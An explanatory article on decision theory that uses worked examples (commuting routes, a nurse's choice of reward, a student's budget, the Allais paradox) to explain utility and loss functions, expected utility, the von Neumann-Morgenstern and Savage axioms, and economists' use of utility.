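# Utility as a common scale for competing goals, and loss as negative utility

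## Why would an agent with several goals need a single number?

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy and which risks they accept. Statisticians use loss functions in much the same way, but these give higher numbers to worse results. Both tools are for an agent that has several goals and cannot fully achieve them all at once.

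A traveller crossing a city wants to save both time and money, and has three routes to choose from. Route A takes 30 minutes and costs $6 in tolls, route B takes 40 minutes and costs $2, and route C takes 55 minutes and is free. The outcome of a route is what the traveller ends up with after taking it, in every respect they care about. Attributes are the measurable respects in which outcomes differ, here time and money. The choice would be easy if one route were both the quickest and the cheapest, but A is the quickest and C is the cheapest. B is neither, but it could still be the best choice.

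The best choice depends on how much money a minute is worth to the traveller. Moving from C to B saves 15 minutes for $2, or about 13 cents a minute. Moving from B to A saves another 10 minutes for $4, or 40 cents a minute. So C is best for anyone who values a minute at less than about 13 cents, B from there up to 40 cents, and A above that. The value of a minute in dollars is an exchange rate, meaning how much of one good the traveller would give up for a unit of another. The traveller can use this rate to convert each option's minutes into dollars and add them to its price.

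| Route | Minutes | Tolls | Total at 10 cents a minute | Total at 30 cents | Total at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $6 | $9.00 | $15.00 | **$21.00** |
| B | 40 | $2 | $6.00 | **$14.00** | $22.00 |
| C | 55 | $0 | **$5.50** | $16.50 | $27.50 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The traveller who values a minute at 30 cents prefers B to A and A to C. Subtracting each of that traveller's totals from 20 gives utilities of 5 for A, 6 for B and 3.5 for C. The 20 is arbitrary, since starting from 100 or doubling every score would leave B on top and the gaps in the same proportion. Utility is not another good that the traveller wants alongside time and money. In Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work, an agent likes chocolate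 ice cream. The agent wants the ice cream, and the utility only measures how strongly it wants it compared with other things. The wants need not be selfish. A traveller could add the exhaust that people along the route breathe as a third attribute and put a price on it.

Many people would rather not name a price for their time, and would decide each morning by feel. That can leave them worse off on both counts. Suppose the traveller pays for A on Monday, because time seems precious, and takes C on Tuesday, because $6 seems a lot, although the two days are alike in every way that matters. The two trips use up 85 minutes and $6. Taking B both times would have used 80 minutes and $4. On Monday the traveller bought minutes at 40 cents each, and on Tuesday they turned down minutes at 13 cents. Any steady price, high or low, would have prevented the waste. (If there was a job interview on Monday,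 the days were not alike, and a minute may really have been worth more.)

Some institutions have to state their prices openly. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) converts travellers' time into dollars when it assesses bids for freight and highway grants. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a USDOT briefing for applicants, uses a rate of $21.80 an hour, or about 36 cents a minute. At that rate B beats A by 37 cents. For personal trips between cities the federal rate is $28.20 an hour, or 47 cents a minute, according to a comparison of state and federal values by California's transportation department, Caltrans (2026). At that rate A wins. Federal guidance also doubles the value of time that people spend waiting. Even a single department therefore puts different prices on an hour depending on how people spend it, so a careful description of the outcome has to include that.

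More attributes can go on the same scale. In a USDOT example, a $50 million project would separate a road from a railway at a crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each and where seven people have died in ten years. The time saved is worth $403,155 a year. The department counts $13.7 million for each death that a project can expect to prevent, so the safety gain is worth $9.59 million a year. At the department's rates for time and safety, preventing one expected death is worth as much as preventing about 628,000 hours of delay. Without some such rate, the department could not add the two benefits or compare them with the cost of construction, though some readers will find this figure too low and others will dislike the comparison itself. A scale on which an agent can compare and add the gains and losses of different goals is a common currency, a phrase that Wahde (2007),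 in *Utility and rational decision-making*, applies to utility itself. Dollars are the common currency in the crossing example, but utility is more general and can cover goals that nobody buys or sells.

### When the travel time is uncertain

Now suppose that the 40 minutes for route B was only an average. The trip takes 35 minutes in light traffic and 55 in heavy traffic, which occurs one day in four, and the traveller has to choose a route before knowing which it will be. Traffic is the state, the unknown fact that the outcome of an action depends on. Decision theorists call a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each a lottery. Route B is a lottery with a 75% chance of a 35-minute trip and a 25% chance of a 55-minute trip, each costing $2.

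The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, with p(s) for the probability of state s and u(a, s) for the utility of what action a leads to in that state:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

For the traveller at 30 cents a minute, the figures are these.

| Route | Utility in light traffic (0.75) | Utility in heavy traffic (0.25) | Expected utility |
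|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 6 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

B is still the best route overall, although it is the worst of the three in heavy traffic. A traveller who gets stuck on B has had bad luck rather than made a bad choice. If the probability of heavy traffic rose above five in twelve, about 42%, A would be the better route.

An agent usually has to work out the utility of each whole outcome before averaging. In this table the traveller could have skipped the states and used route B's average time of 40 minutes, because each minute lowers utility by the same amount. That shortcut fails if, for example, the traveller has to catch a train 50 minutes after setting out and missing it is as bad as losing $20. In heavy traffic, route B then has a utility of −18.5 and route C has −16.5. The expected utility of B falls from 6 to 1, which makes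 A, at 5, the clear choice, even though the average time on B is still 40 minutes.

The train changed the decision by changing the gaps between the four possible outcomes, even though their order stayed the same. B in light traffic is still the best, followed by A, then C, then B in heavy traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a smaller example, in which someone going for a walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the outcomes are scored 10 for dry with free hands, 5 for dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If they are scored 8, 4 and 2, in the same order, leaving it at home has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4. An agent needs only a ranking when the outcome of each action is certain, but under uncertainty it also needs to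 know how much better one outcome is than another.

### Counting downwards

The traveller might find it more natural to add up the cost of each route, counting tolls and time at 30 cents a minute, and look for the lowest total. The table below shows these totals for every route except the train.

| Route | Cost in light traffic (0.75) | Cost in heavy traffic (0.25) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
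| A | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| B | $12.50 | $18.50 | $14.00 |
| C | $16.50 | $16.50 | $16.50 |

Each cost is 20 minus the matching entry in the table of utilities, so the route with the highest expected utility has the lowest expected cost. Wahde notes that biologists who study animal behaviour tend to work with costs, such as energy spent. Statisticians tend to do the same, and they call the cost a loss. A loss function measures how bad an action is in a given state, and a good action keeps the loss small.

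The habit suits statisticians' problems, where the action is often an estimate and the obvious way to score an estimate is by how far off it is. If the traveller tells a friend to expect them in 40 minutes and the trip takes 55, the estimate is off by 15 minutes, whereas a perfect estimate would be off by zero. A loss may not always be just a utility with its sign changed. A route's loss is measured from spending nothing, while an estimate's loss is measured from a perfect answer, and the three-route example is too simple to show whether that difference matters.

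### Describing choices, advising on them, computing them

People who talk about an agent's utility function may mean any of three easily confused things: that the function describes the agent's choices, that the agent ought to choose as if it had one, or that something inside the agent calculates utilities.

Suppose a commuter has driven route B for years out of habit and has never thought about what a minute is worth. An economist can infer that the commuter acts as if a minute were worth somewhere between 13 and 40 cents. If the toll on B then rises from $2 to $4, B is no longer the best route at any value of a minute, so the economist predicts that the commuter will switch to A if their minute is worth more than 24 cents and to C if it is worth less. If the prediction is right, the utility function describes the commuter's choices, whatever the commuter was thinking. Preferences that meet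 certain consistency conditions, the axioms of utility theory, "can be represented as maximising" utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Even then, the choices don't determine the exact utilities. Arbital gives chocolate ice cream a utility of 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0, works out which of three gambles the agent would take, and notes that a utility of 8.1 for chocolate would have led to the same choices.

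Advice can be good even if people ignore it. Expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real decisions, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this does not settle whether people should decide by it. No single price per minute fits the choices of the traveller who took A on Monday and C on Tuesday, which is why someone might advise them to find one. The advice leaves open what to value, so someone who prices a minute at a cent and someone who prices it at a dollar can both follow it perfectly. Following it also need not involve any arithmetic. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma separates using the theory to judge whether an action was rational from using it to reach a decision. She illustrates the second use with the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. The year has a utility of 200 if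 the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home has a utility of 100. The boat is the better choice because its expected utility is 110. But an action can be rational by the theory's standard even if the agent calculated nothing, and if most people are bad at such sums, they may do better with a simple rule of thumb.

Whether an agent computes utilities internally is a factual question about that agent, and some machines plainly do. Wahde describes robots whose programs contain a utility function for each behaviour, with sensor readings among the inputs, and activate whichever behaviour currently scores highest. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, fastens itself to a rock and sweeps food into its mouth. When something noxious drifts past, it may turn away, stop feeding, contract or finally break loose, broadly in order of increasing energy. A model that gives every response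 a utility and always picks the largest reproduces this behaviour quite accurately, including the times when the animal skips a step. But *Stentor* has no nervous system and does not weigh its options in any ordinary sense.

People fall somewhere between the robot and *Stentor*, and scholars disagree about how to interpret the theory when it is applied to them. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers mostly take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists mostly treat them as a way of representing preferences. Okasha thinks the philosophers' reading is better for describing what people do, but the economists' reading is indispensable for saying what they ought to do. If utility is the strength of a desire, "maximise expected utility" means that an agent should pursue what it wants most, allowing for the odds. If utility only represents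 preferences, then, as Thoma explains, the advice is to have coherent preferences, because an agent with coherent preferences is already maximising expected utility.

If a utility function fits someone's choices well, that is some evidence that its numbers track what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leans towards this as the best explanation, but grants that the fitted numbers need not match the person's actual desires. A good fit is much weaker evidence about how the person decides, since the commuter on route B would make the same trips whether they did the sum every morning or had not thought about it in ten years.

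## When do an agent's preferences fit on one utility scale?

The traveller could put time and money on one scale because they had a price per minute in mind. Many goals have no price. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can still put these goals on one scale if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions.

In the conditions, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that it likes them equally. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise, and A, B and C may themselves be lotteries. The examples in this table use the same foods that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use to illustrate the conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*: an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

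| Axiom | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both | The agent prefers the apple, prefers the banana, or likes them equally. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | An agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate prefers the apple to the chocolate. |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some chance of an apple, with chocolate otherwise, is exactly as good as a banana. |
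| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p above 0 and below 1 | An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails". |

According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. If the preferences break even one condition, no such function exists.

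Completeness requires an agent to have a view about every pair of options, though it allows ties. The textbook section *Preferences and Utility*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defends this by arguing that an agent has to act, and by acting it implicitly prefers what it takes. This defence is fairly weak, since a person can pick one of two careers without having any view of which is better. The defence of transitivity is stronger. Suppose an agent likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, but strictly prefers chocolate to an apple. If it starts with the apple, it will pay a little to swap it for chocolate. It will then swap the chocolate for a banana and the banana for the apple at no charge, after which it will be willing to pay for the chocolate again. Decision theorists call such an agent a money pump.

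Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it to get something slightly better. Savage observes in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) that people put their whole fortune at slight risk every day to avoid smaller losses, so financial ruin, at least, does not seem to be such an outcome. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) that an agent with such an outcome would need a list of numbers in order of priority instead of a single utility.

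The independence axiom has caused the most argument. One worry is that goods can improve or spoil each other. Savage imagines someone who would rather eat army rations at every meal than caviar at every meal. Independence implies that this person should also prefer rations for sure to a lottery with a 90% chance of rations and a 10% chance of caviar. But they might well choose the lottery if they could draw again before each meal, because they would enjoy caviar occasionally. Savage replies that these are two different lotteries. A single draw determines which one food the person eats for a whole year, while repeated draws lead to a mixed diet, which the person has not yet compared with anything. The axiom applies to lotteries in which the agent gets only one of the prizes, so the prizes cannot improve or spoil each other.

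### Building the scale

Suppose a hospital wants to thank a nurse and can offer an operation to end their knee pain, a month's leave to visit family abroad, or $3,000. The nurse has never thought of health, family and money as amounts of the same thing. They like the operation best, then the visit, then the money, and getting nothing least. The construction starts by giving the best outcome, the operation, a utility of 1 and the worst, getting nothing, a utility of 0.

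To place the visit on the scale, the hospital offers the nurse a choice between the visit for certain and a lottery with probability p of the operation and nothing otherwise. The nurse takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and the visit when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the nurse likes the two equally, and that value is the utility of the visit. The hospital can find it by repeatedly halving the range. If the nurse takes the visit when p is 40% and the lottery when p is 60%, the hospital next asks about 50%. Suppose the nurse gives these answers.

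| Outcome | Goal | Equally good lottery | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Health | 100% chance of the operation | 1 |
| Visit | Family | 50% chance of the operation | 0.5 |
| $3,000 | Money | 20% chance of the operation | 0.2 |
| Nothing | None | 0% chance of the operation | 0 |

The visit, the operation and the $3,000 are now on one scale, which also determines how the nurse should choose in new cases. Suppose the hospital offers either the visit or a coin toss between the operation and the $3,000. To the nurse, $3,000 is as good as a 0.2 chance of the operation, so by independence one can replace the other in the coin toss. The toss is then as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 chance of the operation. The visit is only as good as a 0.5 chance, so the nurse should take the toss.

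The 0.6 is also the expected utility of the toss. The core of the proof is to apply the same swap to any lottery over the four outcomes. This reduces the lottery to a single chance of the operation, and that chance always equals the lottery's expected utility. Independence implies that an agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so the agent ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

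The argument also requires that the nurse care only about the overall probabilities, not about whether one draw or two produced them. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists this as a separate axiom, nicknamed "no fun in gambling", while other versions build it into the definition of a lottery. A nurse who enjoyed the suspense of a second draw would have to count the suspense as part of the outcome.

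### Which features of the numbers have meaning

The scale's endpoints, 0 and 1, were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 50 and subtracting 10 gives 40 for the operation, 15 for the visit, 0 for the money and −10 for nothing. The expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way, so the lotteries stay in the same order. Replacing u by au + b, with a above zero, is called a positive affine transformation. The second half of the theorem is that only these transformations leave an agent's expected-utility ranking of lotteries unchanged.

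A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, since on the new scale it belongs to the $3,000 instead of to getting nothing. The original utilities of 0.5 and 0.2 also don't show that the visit is two and a half times as good as the money, because on the new scale that ratio would be 15 divided by 0.

Ratios of differences do have meaning. The step from the visit up to the operation is 0.5 on the old scale, and the step from the money up to the visit is 0.3. On the new scale the steps are 25 and 15, so the first is five-thirds of the second on both scales. Bowling and colleagues show how to express any such ratio as a preference between lotteries, without using utilities. Here the ratio means that the nurse is indifferent between the visit and a lottery with a 3/8 chance of the operation and a 5/8 chance of the money, which anyone can check by offering the nurse that choice.

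Savage recalls critics who objected that economists had already shown that only the order of utilities is meaningful. He blamed confusion over the word "utility". The squares of the nurse's utilities (1, 0.25, 0.04 and 0) rank outcomes that are certain just as well as the originals. But the nurse prefers the visit to a 40% chance of the operation, by 0.5 to 0.4, and averaging the squares would reverse this preference, giving 0.25 for the visit and 0.4 for the lottery. Under uncertainty, only the original utilities and their positive affine transformations fit the nurse's preferences.

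An agent's choices between lotteries give a scale for comparing its own goals, but not for comparing its goals with another agent's. A colleague of the nurse may also have a utility of 1 for the operation and 0 for nothing, but only because someone chose the same end points for both scales. The matching numbers are no evidence that the two want the operation equally badly. Multiplying the colleague's utilities by 100 would change none of the colleague's choices, but it would make those utilities far outweigh the nurse's in any joint total.

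### Where the probabilities come from

Unlike the nurse, who got the odds from the hospital, the traveller isn't told the probability of heavy traffic. Two later theorems derive such probabilities, along with utilities, from the agent's preferences.

The simpler of the two appeared in 1963, when Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann used known chances to measure unknown ones, as *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) recounts. A roulette lottery has stated probabilities, while the payout of a horse lottery depends on which horse wins. In the traveller's case, traffic can replace the horse race. Suppose the traveller can choose between $100 if traffic is heavy and $100 if a roulette wheel stops on a winning slot. If they like the two bets equally when a quarter of the slots win, their probability of heavy traffic is 25%.

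Anscombe and Aumann assumed that the agent maximises expected utility when the chances are known, including when the prizes of the roulette lottery are themselves horse lotteries. They also assumed that improving the prize for one horse never makes the whole bet worse, and that the agent doesn't mind whether the wheel spins before or after the race. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it had a probability for each horse and maximised expected utility. The course notes *Subjective Probability* add that the probabilities are unique as long as the agent prefers some prize to another.

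Savage's theorem does not use the wheel. It starts from preferences between acts, where an act specifies what would happen in each state. In Savage's example, someone is about to break two eggs, one brown and one white. They can bet on either egg and win a dollar if it is good. Whatever happens, they will get two good eggs in exchange for these. If they bet on the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good than the white one. This works only if the size of the prize does not affect which egg they choose.

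To turn "more probable" into a number, Savage assumes that the agent can split the world into ever finer events, for instance by imagining a long run of coin tosses. It follows that the world divides into any number of equally probable events. If an agent would rather bet on the egg than on seven out of ten such events, but would rather bet on eight out of ten than on the egg, then the agent's probability for the egg is between 0.7 and 0.8. Finer divisions narrow this range. With these probabilities, Savage constructs the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

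The sure-thing principle serves as the independence condition here. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage formalizes this as the postulate that if two acts lead to the same result in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that shared result is.

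Both theorems assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. They need this assumption because if $100 were worth more to the traveller in heavy traffic, the traveller's bets would reflect that as well as how likely they thought heavy traffic was. Savage considers someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic, who would prefer the suit if the picnic were near water and the racket if it were not. He replies that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit. The value of these outcomes does not depend on where the picnic is.

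The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* calls the resulting theory, subjective expected utility, the canonical theory of choice. Economists adopted it as their standard account of rationality, even though Savage had meant it to give conventional statistics a new foundation and admitted that this had failed (Giocoli 2011, *From Wald to Savage*).

### The Allais paradox

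The best-known challenge to independence came from the French economist Maurice Allais. He put two choices to people, each between two gambles.

| | Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| | 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

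Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2 because they do not want to risk getting nothing when they could be rich for certain. Many of them also choose gamble 4 over gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and its prize is five times as large.

No utility function fits both choices. Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, let nothing have a utility of 0 and $500,000 a utility of 1, and write h for the utility of $2,500,000. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

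1 > 0.10h + 0.89, so h < 1.1.

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that

0.10h > 0.11, so h > 1.1.

The clash with independence is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each gamble, as Savage suggested.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
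| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Let A be $500,000 for certain, and let B be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gambles 1 and 3 both give an 11% chance of A, and gambles 2 and 4 both give an 11% chance of B. The remaining 89% chance gives $500,000 in both gambles 1 and 2, and nothing in both gambles 3 and 4. By independence, the agent should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 3 to gamble 4, exactly when it prefers A to B, so choosing 1 and 4 breaks the axiom.

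Savage himself chose 1 and 4 when Allais put the choices to him over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, according to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). Savage later worked through the ticket table. Tickets 12 to 100 gave the same result whichever gamble he took in each pair, so he asked only what he would want if the ticket were one of the first eleven. He found he would rather keep a gift of $500,000 than swap it for a ten-to-one chance of $2,500,000. He therefore stayed with gamble 1 but switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that "I have corrected an error".

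Savage compares this to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 hardly seems different. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. In both cases, a large common element made a difference look smaller or larger than it would by itself.

The defence works only if the person finds it convincing. Savage concedes that anyone who still holds both preferences after thorough deliberation must give up or modify the sure-thing principle. Dietrich and colleagues quote a similar test from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who counts behaviour as rational for someone if they do not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. By that standard, a person who studies the ticket table and still prefers gambles 1 and 4 is choosing rationally.

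Even people who accept that their preferences are inconsistent need not correct them as Savage did. Someone else might look at the first eleven tickets, decide that they would take the ten-to-one chance, and switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues argue that policymakers who want to correct people's errors can know that a person's preferences are inconsistent without knowing which ones the person would want to change. They see nothing wrong with Savage using his reasoning to revise his own preferences, but they do not think it entitles an expert to revise other people's.

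Another reply is that the table may leave out regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing gamble 2 has given up a certain $500,000, and may regret it for years. With gamble 4 they would probably have won nothing anyway. If "nothing, after giving up $500,000" is worse than plain "nothing", the gambles have different outcomes from those in the table, and choosing 1 and 4 may fit a utility function after all. Savage allows this kind of redescription in other cases. For example, a pilot who risks death in a stunt may seem to gain nothing by it, but he may need to convince colleagues of his courage. Savage also warns that a theorist who redescribes outcomes too freely can make the theory fit any behaviour, and he knows of no firm rule for when to stop. Counting regret seems reasonable if the person thinks it worth paying to avoid, but is less convincing if the only reason to count it is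 to rescue the axiom.

Independence may also not be the only axiom in question. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests moving the debate to transitivity and to the principle that only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter in comparing uncertain acts. Savage's table relies on the second principle, because Allais described the gambles by their probabilities and mentioned no tickets. A person could accept Savage's reasoning about tickets and still deny that it applies to gambles with separate draws.

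Because so many people choose 1 and 4, the theorem fails as an exact description of people, but its axioms might still be good advice. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such inconsistencies once they notice them, which would let the axioms still serve as advice. Dietrich and colleagues observe that the two described no reasoning by which people would make these corrections. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that Savage's case for the axioms as advice itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. The ticket table provides a good argument for independence as advice, though not everybody is bound to accept it.

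### What the theorem leaves open

If an agent satisfies the axioms, its goals fit on a common scale, and its own preferences determine where each goal falls. The hospital learned that the visit had a utility of 0.5 by asking the nurse to compare it with a chance of the operation. If the nurse had not known how to answer, the theorem could not have supplied the number. To find an exchange rate between family and money, the nurse would look for a sum of money that also has a utility of 0.5. The nurse might value the visit at $10,000 this way, while a colleague with the same options and equally consistent preferences might value it at $500.

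The axioms even allow preferences that look reckless. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes Chris, who badly wants a $30 toy, would also like a $20 one, and otherwise cares little about money. With $29, Chris would gladly stake $9 against $1 on a fair coin toss, even though the bet loses $4 on average. Winning would buy the better toy, and losing would still leave enough for the cheaper one.

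The same freedom applies to more serious goals, such as preventing deaths. A department could satisfy all four axioms while valuing each prevented death at $1 million or $100 million instead of USDOT's $13.7 million. Showing that one of these figures is wrong requires an argument about the value of safety, which the theorem doesn't include.

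## How do economists use utility?

Economists usually take people's goals as given and ask what people will do when prices, incomes or risks change. If nothing is uncertain, a ranking of the options is enough to predict what someone will buy, so economists don't need the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed.

### Trade-offs on a budget

Suppose a student has $480 to spend this year on concerts, at $40 each, and restaurant meals, at $20 each. Suppose also that x concerts and y meals give the student a utility of u = √(xy). Six concerts and twelve meals have a utility of √72, or about 8.5. Eight concerts and nine meals have the same utility, and so do twelve concerts and six meals. A curve through all the bundles that the student likes equally is an indifference curve.

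The steepness of the curve at any point is the number of meals that the student would give up for one more concert. Economists call this exchange rate the marginal rate of substitution (MRS), where "marginal" means that it applies to small changes. It is the utility that a little more x adds, divided by the utility that a little more y adds:

MRS = (∂u/∂x) / (∂u/∂y) = (½√(y/x)) / (½√(x/y)) = y/x

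The traveller's rate was fixed at 30 cents a minute, but the student's rate depends on how much of each good they already have. With six concerts and twelve meals, the student would trade two meals for another concert, but with twelve concerts and six meals, they would trade only half a meal.

If we replace u with its logarithm, log u = ½ log x + ½ log y, a little more x adds 1/(2x) per unit and a little more y adds 1/(2y) per unit, so the ratio is still y/x. Any other transformation that keeps the bundles in the same order also leaves the rate unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning only the order of the numbers matters. A bundle with a utility of 8 is better than one with a utility of 4, but that doesn't mean it is twice as good.

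These three bundles each use up the student's budget.

| Concerts | Meals | Utility | Meals the student would give up for another concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 7.3 | 0.67 |

At these prices, going to another concert always means giving up two meals. With three concerts, the student would give up as many as six meals for another, so they should buy more, but with nine they should buy fewer. The best bundle is six concerts and twelve meals, where the rate at which the student is willing to trade meals for concerts equals the price ratio, 40/20. This equality holds for anyone who buys some of both goods and can adjust the amounts finely. Someone who hates concerts will buy none, and may value a concert at far less than two meals.

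Prices therefore indicate something about what people would pay for the next concert, but little about how much they care for concerts in general. A friend with the same budget and a utility of x^¾ y^¼ would buy nine concerts and six meals. The friend likes concerts much more, but at that point would also trade two meals for one more concert.

The functions √(xy) and log √(xy) rank every combination of goods the student could buy in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently, as the nurse's utilities and their squares did.

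### Money and the utility of money

In the seventeenth century, mathematicians valued a gamble at its average payout. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens considered a game in which someone hides three shillings in one hand and seven in the other. He held that choosing a hand was worth five shillings, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954, first published in 1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli objected that this rule ignores who is gambling. He imagined a very poor man whose lottery ticket has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 on average, but the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price. Both can be right if they compare the utility of the money rather than the amount.

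Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. He applied this to a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg, a route on which five ships in a hundred sank. Insurance cost 800 rubles, although the average loss was 500. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and an insurer should offer it at that price if he has at least 14,243.

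Another Swiss mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had suggested in 1728 that the value of money might grow with its square root. That makes for easier sums. Suppose someone has $400, faces an even chance of losing $300, and has a utility of u = √w, where w is their wealth. They will end up with $400 or $100, so their expected utility is

0.5 × √400 + 0.5 × √100 = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the gamble. Here it is $225, because √225 = 15, the gamble's expected utility. The gamble leaves the person with $250 on average, so they would give up as much as $25 of average wealth to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call this $25 the risk premium, and they call a person risk-averse if they prefer a gamble's average for certain to the gamble itself. This person is risk-averse because the square root rises more and more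 slowly as wealth grows. Going from $250 down to $100 lowers their utility by 5.8, while going from $250 up to $400 raises it by only 4.2.

The person would pay up to $175 for full insurance, which is the average loss of $150 plus a risk premium of $25. Someone with $10,000 and the same utility function would pay a risk premium of only about 57 cents to avoid the same gamble. The richer person could insure the poorer one for $160, and both would be better off, much like Bernoulli's merchant and insurer.

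Money cannot be the common scale for such decisions. The gamble is worth $250 on average, but this person prefers a certain $240, which has a utility of about 15.5. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to them when they have $100 as when they have $400, so adding dollars across the two outcomes mixes units of different value. The amounts have to be converted to utility before they are added. The traveller's tolls did not need this step, because the utility curve is almost straight over a few dollars. Bernoulli made the same point about games with trivial stakes.

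The utility of extra money may depend on more than a person's wealth. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The extra money may be worth more to him than to a poorer man who is already free. Bernoulli treated such cases as rare exceptions, though they follow from his own principle that utility depends on a person's circumstances.

### From pleasure to choice

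Bernoulli also had no doubt that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. The two men's choices could not show this, because each man's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit. The claim makes sense if utility is something they both feel.

Many early economists thought of utility in terms of pleasure. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in the 1780s, used "utility" for a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment. Nobody could build one, and indifference curves do not require one. By the late 1930s most economists had settled for ordinal utility, which only ranks options. They also gave up averaging utilities over uncertain outcomes. Moscati writes that expected utility had few supporters among economists until von Neumann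 and Morgenstern revived it in the 1940s.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting with what people buy. If the student buys six concerts and twelve meals when they could have afforded nine concerts and six meals, they have revealed a preference for what they bought. Utility then summarizes such choices. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the condition for such a summary to exist when someone picks one thing from each set of options. Removing options the person rejected must never change what they pick.

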